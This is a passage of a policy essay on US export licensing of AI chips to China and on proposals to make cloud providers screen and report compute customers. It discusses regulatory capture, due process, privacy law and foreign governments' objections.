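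These were approvals rather than sales. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) points out that the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. Nvidia later shipped some H200s, but the records don't show how many chips reached China. One analyst said sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together account for about 31% of the approved chips. The Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, so BIS can't have ignored a listing in those cases.

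Two details suggest weak checks. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the ratings couldn't help an official decide which buyers to investigate. Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and connections to companies under sanctions. BIS may not have approved sales to them, since Mast spoke only of what it would mean "if" it had.

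Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. It said its shipments were legal and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said it complied with the law. BIS said that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on refusals too.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious national security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, noted that officials had approved only about one in four of the chips requested, which was "not that many". But an approval rate is weak evidence of how careful a review was, because a company that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs, and an agency can refuse most requests and still approve the wrong ones.

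### Does the H200 decision count as capture?

The decision to allow H200 sales is a good case for Carpenter and Moss's test, because Huang has testified about it and many of the licensing records are public.

Policy moved in Nvidia's favour. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) explains that in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusing such licences with case-by-case review. It is much harder to establish whether policy also moved away from the public interest. It did if the public interest is to keep advanced chips out of China, but one can also argue that selling an older chip keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes business from Huawei. Carpenter and Moss don't expect everyone to agree on the public interest, but a charge of capture will convince only people who accept the critic's view of it.

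Nvidia probably caused part of the change. It had wanted access to China for years, and Huang settled the terms with Trump in person. Another explanation is that Trump had concluded the H200 posed less of a risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Both explanations may be true, since Nvidia could have supplied the argument about Huawei. This part of the test requires only that the industry plausibly contributed, so it is probably met.

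The episode doesn't meet the whole test, because it shows strong industry influence but not a clear departure from the public interest. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but that doesn't settle the question, because an industry can capture a regulator without breaking any law.

A narrower charge, that the checks on H200 sales look poor by the government's own standard, is easier to support. The government's conditions were supposed to keep the chips away from China's military and from smugglers. Teter knew of no inspections by Nvidia of H200s after they had reached China, although people had used the company's internal hotline to raise concerns about diversion. This is Representative Gregory Meeks's account of the testimony, reported in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*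 (The Intellectualist, 2026). Meeks is the committee's leading Democrat and a critic of the policy.

Proving the narrower charge would require showing that Nvidia caused the weakness. The best evidence would come from comparing the customer checks Nvidia rejected in February 2026 with those in the final licences. If BIS dropped the checks Nvidia rejected without a good technical reason, that would come close to proving the charge. If BIS kept them, the fault would lie in enforcement.

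### Does it help that there are so few firms?

Van Loo argues that large companies may be easier to supervise than traditional gatekeepers such as auditors. Agencies already regulate large companies, so they don't have to start overseeing a new class of firm. This argument applies well to compute, because even a small agency could assign a permanent team to each of the largest chip and cloud companies, which it could never do for every AI developer. But Van Loo also warns that a badly designed scheme could give private firms "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", since courts seldom review how agencies enforce the law.

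Having few firms also makes lobbying easier. Nvidia can lobby alone, whereas a thousand small companies would struggle to organise because each would rather let the others pay. Having few firms probably makes inspections easier but weakens penalties, since a threat to ban Nvidia's exports, for example, would be hard to believe.

Disagreement among the firms is a better protection. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because they buy enormous numbers of those chips, while Nvidia wanted to choose its own customers. AI developers have their own interests too. *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (The News International, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed for AI safety rules while Trump has increasingly echoed Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In September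 2026, Trump called Huang from the stage of a technology conference and said that robots would not take over the world.

When firms disagree, a regulator can learn the weak points in one company's argument from its rival. But Nvidia still won on the GAIN AI Act, with the White House on its side. The firms would also probably agree on some subjects. None would want liability for a customer's misconduct, for instance, and a cloud company with its own AI division would prefer not to report on itself. On those subjects, officials would need advice from people who don't work for any of the firms.

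### Which safeguards could work?

Choosing inspection targets at random would stop officials from leaving out firms with powerful friends. A computer could pick chip serial numbers or customer files to check each month, and the agency would have to explain any inspection it skipped. Officials could still fail to impose serious penalties, as happened after Gujarat's extra inspections.

A second agency could catch what BIS overlooks. Several departments already review chip licences, but all of them answer to the president, so they offer little protection when the pressure comes from the White House. A body that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, would be more independent. It could re-examine a random sample of licences each year and report on whether BIS had checked the buyers. It couldn't overturn a decision, and it would need access to companies' secrets, but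 BIS would know that outsiders might read any file.

Publishing statistics takes little effort, and within a day of the House committee's release, people outside the government were arguing about approval rates and named buyers. But the release required a special vote, and it came about six months after the period it covered, in the middle of a scandal. It would be more useful for BIS to regularly publish how many chips each seller had asked to export, received approval for and shipped, and how many of the shipped chips inspectors had later found in place. The last two figures would keep people from mistaking approvals for sales. Companies would object that this revealed their business plans, but a three-month delay would remove much of the harm.

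Rewarding whistleblowers would make the regulator less dependent on the firms for information, because employees often know what their company hasn't told the government. The people who used Nvidia's hotline could report only to the company. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. On the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, enough to compensate most people for a lost career.

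Such a reward depends on the agency imposing a penalty. If BIS chose to leave a company alone, the informant would get nothing unless the law also let private people bring cases themselves, as the False Claims Act does. Rewards would do even less for AI safety under present law. An employee who reported that an American customer was training a dangerous but lawful model would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

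## Is it legitimate to give private firms this task?

Even if companies had no influence over the regulator, a gatekeeper law would have employees of Amazon or Nvidia investigate other companies and sometimes cut them off. A government agency that did this would usually have to give reasons and might have to defend them in court. But cloud companies already have much of this power under their own contracts, and have used it without a gatekeeper law.

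### Three customers that lost their cloud services

Amazon hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account the next day. Amazon cited its acceptable use policy and said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also let Amazon act immediately against a customer in breach. Parler was offline for about five weeks, until it found a smaller host. Parler did get a court to review the suspension, but the court was enforcing rules that Amazon had written.

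In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had not looked at the unit's data and had relied on its own business records and the Guardian's reporting. Israel could perhaps have sued over the contract, but the Palestinians whose calls were stored had no contract and no obvious way to make Microsoft act sooner.

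Microsoft also cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner in July 2025. Nayara complained that an American company was applying European law in India. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days, before the court ruled.

An AI developer could be in a worse position than any of these customers. Parler needed ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, but few providers could supply 25,000 advanced chips at short notice.

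### Can a customer challenge a mistake?

The law forbids banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports, and banks often close accounts without giving a reason. If a compute law copied these practices, a developer could lose its provider over an error it had no chance to correct. Such errors could be common. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, the provider's check flagged 116, of whom 98 were honest. If the provider refused everyone it flagged, about five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

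The US Constitution gives a refused customer little help. Its guarantee of due process usually requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before taking their property, but it doesn't bind private companies. In Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison (1974), a Pennsylvania woman argued that her electricity company should have given her a hearing before it cut off her power. The Supreme Court held that the company was not acting for the state, even though it was a heavily regulated monopoly. A cloud provider that refused a customer under its own policy would have an even stronger defence.

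The customer has more rights when officials make the decision. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

Supporters of screening can reply that a secret report is no more unfair than a police inquiry, since detectives don't announce their suspicions either. That is reasonable as long as the report only starts an inquiry. But refusing a customer harms them immediately, and they already know they were refused, so there is less to gain from hiding the reason.

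Other laws already require companies to explain refusals. An American lender that rejects a loan application must generally tell the applicant within 30 days, and either give specific reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to explain suspensions based on illegal content or a breach of their terms.

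Explanations would also help some wrongdoers. A front company that learned which shareholder had exposed it could replace him with someone harder to trace. The provider could limit this by naming the shareholder without revealing how it found him.

Leaving decisions to officials doesn't guarantee a fair process. Airlines have to turn away anyone on the government's No Fly List, and for years the government would not confirm to passengers that they were on it. The government changed the procedure for Americans only after a court found it inadequate in 2014. Export law has a similar weakness, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but it has little chance of getting a court to reconsider.

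### Are a customer's usage records private?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Banks challenged the Bank Secrecy Act on this ground in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974) and lost. The Supreme Court held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government would still need legal process to see them. It also upheld the duty to report large cash transactions in which the bank takes part. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty could violate customers' privacy.

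In United States v. Miller (1976), federal agents had used subpoenas to obtain the bank records of a man they suspected of running an untaxed whiskey distillery. He said the subpoenas were defective, but the Supreme Court held that he couldn't object because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress thought the ruling went too far, and in 1978 it gave bank customers some rights to be notified and to object. Those rights cover individuals and small partnerships but not companies.

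In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been over seven days. It reasoned that such records reveal far more about a person than cheques do, and that people can hardly avoid creating them because they need a phone to take part in modern life.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of this data was not a search, and that users had chosen to turn the service on. The Court rejected both arguments and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

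The ruling matters for cloud computing because the Court compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer's code, training data and model weights are much closer to those documents than to the bank records in *Miller*, so the government would probably need a warrant to make a provider hand them over. Names, payment details and invoices look more like the bank records, and *Chatrie* did not overrule *Miller*.

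Chip-hours and power readings are harder to classify. A developer can hardly avoid generating them, and they can show when it is training a new model. But they describe a company's operations rather than a person's private life, and the Court said in Shultz that corporations can't claim the same privacy as individuals. So a duty to report a large customer's total usage would probably survive a challenge.

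The answer is uncertain because the law is moving in more than one direction. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) describes a Supreme Court divided over how to analyse cases like *Chatrie*. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in that case but attacked the third-party doctrine itself, including its application to bank records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

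A duty to inspect customers' work would be legally riskier than a duty to report what the provider already records. American law makes online services report child sexual abuse images they come across, but doesn't require them to look for any. If it did, a court might treat them as agents of the police, and their scans as searches that needed a warrant. A law that ordered cloud providers to read customers' code would have the same problem.

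Providers have their own privacy rights. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because the law gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. In 2019 a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month. A compute law that required regular reports on every customer could face a similar challenge.

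These cases support the arrangement Heim and colleagues proposed, in which the provider keeps most records until the authorities use a legal power to obtain them. Congress would still have to authorise any routine reports, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that sell computing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government.

### Does refusing a customer amount to using state power?

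American constitutional law limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, by agreement with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages that would also bind their competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and objected especially that private businesses might have interests opposed to those of the companies they were regulating. A cloud provider that competes with its customers would have the same conflict of interest in regulating them.

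But Congress can use private companies as helpers. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal agency approved or changed them.

FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) confirmed this approach. Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, mostly in rural and poor areas. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that this was lawful because the non-profit only advised and the FCC decided. But the FCC's supervision can be light, since its rules treat the estimate as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days.

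A duty to report therefore raises few constitutional problems, because the provider supplies information and an official decides what to do with it. The same is true of a duty to refuse companies on a government list. The remote access rule requires the provider to work out more, because it must identify the customer's parent company and count the chips, but the government wrote the test and decides whether to grant the licence.

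The objection is strongest against a law that penalised providers for serving anyone they ought to have considered dangerous, because it would leave providers to decide who is dangerous. A court might still uphold such a law as an ordinary regulation of the provider's own conduct, much as a state can require bars to refuse drunk customers. Van Loo thinks constitutional challenges to this kind of private enforcement are unlikely to succeed, though he notes that some judges have been hostile to giving private parties regulatory authority.

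A law could be constitutional and still let Google decide whether Anthropic was too dangerous to serve. Congress can avoid this by requiring the provider to refer the case to an official. The official would have to examine the case properly, because automatically approving Google's recommendations would give Google the same power in practice.

### What can officials get without a law?

Officials can also pressure a gatekeeper informally. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, sending subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment companies to stop them from processing payments for fraudulent merchants. Some of the fraud was real. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by lenders whose payments it handled.

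But a banking regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had already published a list of merchants it associated with high risk. The list included lawful businesses such as gun shops, tobacco sellers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders sued, saying that regulators were pressuring banks to drop them. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general later found that the agency had played only a minor part in Operation Choke Point, but that the list had created the impression that the FDIC wanted banks to avoid these merchants. The Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

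Trump's executive order on "debanking", issued in August 2025, pushed banks the other way. It cited Choke Point and told regulators to stop criticising banks for "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. Regulators also had to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, such as selling guns, and could penalise those banks.

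These disputes are hard to settle because suspicious activity reports are secret, so a customer who suspects a political motive may never learn the bank's real reason.

An official could put similar pressure on a cloud provider with a phone call. The provider might drop a developer that had annoyed the White House and call it a commercial decision. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. The National Rifle Association had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it. But a developer would have to know about the call before it could sue, and the ruling would help only if the official was trying to suppress the developer's speech.

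Officials can already put pressure on cloud companies that depend on government contracts. A formal law could reduce this pressure or make it worse. It would give officials another threat, because a provider that refused a favour might expect a harsh inspection. But it could also require every request to cut off a customer to be in writing, with a legal ground and the name of an official, and make the regulator publish the number of requests each year. If Congress included these rules, they would probably matter more than the added threat, since officials already have other ways to apply pressure.

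### Customers judged by where their owners are

The remote access rule treats two customers with identical projects differently if only one has a parent company in China. China's commerce ministry has called American chip controls "discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

BIS defends the rule as a way to protect sensitive American technology. A parent company's location is a reasonable sign of which government can put pressure on a subsidiary, and Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But location is a crude test, because the rule also covers a Chinese-owned company whose model reads hospital scans, and only a licence can exempt that company.

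The test concerns where a company is headquartered, not anyone's citizenship or ancestry, so an American company whose founder was born in Shanghai passes. A cautious provider might still refuse it. Employers have made similar mistakes when applying export rules. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that it had discriminated against non-citizen workers while checking their status for export compliance. A compute law would need its own penalty for refusing eligible customers, since wrongly accepting a customer would otherwise be much riskier for a provider.

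A foreign company outside the United States has even less protection than an American one. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Singaporean company that loses its chips in a Malaysian data centre would have to rely on its contract, local law or any appeal BIS offers.

### What foreign governments object to

China's commerce ministry also complains that the United States interferes in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman calling the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". China wants the chips, but its complaint about jurisdiction doesn't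 depend on that. When an operator in Japan turns away a customer from Singapore, it may be enforcing a rule that neither country's legislature passed. The operator could also be sued for obeying, because a 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue those that carry out foreign sanctions against them.

Governments in Southeast Asia have mostly cooperated. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore does not condone companies that use it to evade other countries' laws, and that Thailand promised to examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was asking industry about the likely effects. Indonesian officials had already raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with no chips in them.

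Malaysia's response was more mixed. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it had a strong reason to protect its supply of chips. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position conflicts with the rule, which requires a licence to send chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre but often exempts an American-owned one.

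Johari also told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who had the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). American companies and officials were expecting Malaysia to help enforce a rule without the customer information it needed.

European governments, by contrast, fear that Washington could use American cloud companies against them. Allison and Triolo recall the backlash in France against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts obtain data from servers abroad. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the report added to European worries about relying on American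 companies.

Allison and Triolo's proposal that developers report to their own governments would meet many of these objections, since a French company would answer to French officials. But governments would need years to negotiate such an arrangement. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and then struggled to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to follow. An agreement among allies would also leave out China, whose developers are the main target of the present rule.

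### What would make the arrangement acceptable?

Van Loo's worry about unaccountable authority applies even when a gatekeeper acts in good faith. A federal agency usually must let the public comment on a new rule, and journalists can request its files under the Freedom of Information Act. Neither requirement applies to a company's contracts or its decisions about whom to punish, so Amazon can rewrite its acceptable use policy without consulting anyone.

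He finds that customers' ability to leave is a weak check on the gatekeeper where switching is difficult, as it is for a developer that needs thousands of chips. He therefore relies mainly on a public agency that watches the gatekeepers. His example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which found that credit reporting agencies were not properly checking the companies that supplied their data. It published the criticism and two years later reported that the agencies' procedures had improved.

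Van Loo also points out that the realistic alternative may be no oversight at all, because legislators often won't pay for enough public inspectors. This is a good argument for using gatekeepers, but it doesn't justify leaving their decisions unchecked. An acceptable scheme would need at least these protections:

- **A narrow duty in a statute.** Congress would set the compute threshold and the grounds for refusal. The 2024 identity proposal instead relied on a law from the 1970s that gives presidents broad emergency powers, and Allison and Triolo thought this might invite legal challenges.
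- **Decisions by the state.** The provider would report and an official would decide. In an emergency the provider could pause a job first, but the pause would end after, say, 72 hours unless an official confirmed it.
- **Notice.** The customer would learn the ground for a refusal. A judge could delay this for a limited time if it would ruin an investigation.
- **Appeal.** Somebody outside the agency would review the decision by a fixed deadline. Congress would have to provide for this expressly if BIS ran the scheme.
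- **Audit.** Inspectors would examine refusals as well as approvals, and publish the error rates.

Audits matter because a company can produce a good paper record without restraining anyone. Van Loo cites a health-care company that sent written reprimands to a telemarketer. The company's representative then explained that he was covering himself "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

These protections are affordable only if few customers come under the duty.

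### One mistake under two systems

Suppose a Singapore investment fund owns part of the young company that wants 25,000 chips. The fund has almost the same name as one owned by a supplier of the Chinese military. The law forbids providers to serve companies that the supplier controls, and the provider's ownership database mixes up the two funds. While the company waits for chips, it spends $100,000 a day on salaries and other costs.

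| | Without the protections | With the protections |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | The provider refuses the order without giving a reason and files a secret report | The provider sends the case to the regulator and tells the company which investor caused it |
| Day 12 | The company guesses that its credit was the problem | The company sends the fund's registration number and a list of its owners |
| Day 20 | The company applies to a second provider | The regulator clears the company, and the provider accepts the order |
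| Day 40 | The second provider uses the same database and also refuses | Training is under way |
| Day 120 | A third provider, with a different database, accepts the order | Training is nearly finished |
| Cost of the delay | $11 million | $1 million |

The protections allow an auditor who reviews the case to tell every provider to correct its records. Without them, nobody finds the error, so the next company with the same investor will have the same trouble.

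The protections would have a drawback if the database had been right. The company would learn on day 10 that the provider had noticed the fund, and could try to return with a better disguise. The regulator would have the company's name and its staff's details by then, so this would be harder than starting afresh, but a well-funded buyer might manage it.

Even a fair procedure can't force a provider to take a customer it doesn't want. The provider could avoid the procedure by quoting an unaffordable price or claiming to have no chips available. Congress could require it to serve every customer the regulator had cleared, but that would also stop it from refusing customers under its own rules, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. A milder rule would require the provider to state in writing whether a compliance concern had influenced its refusal, and penalise it for lying. The customer would then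 at least know whether it had a mistake to correct.
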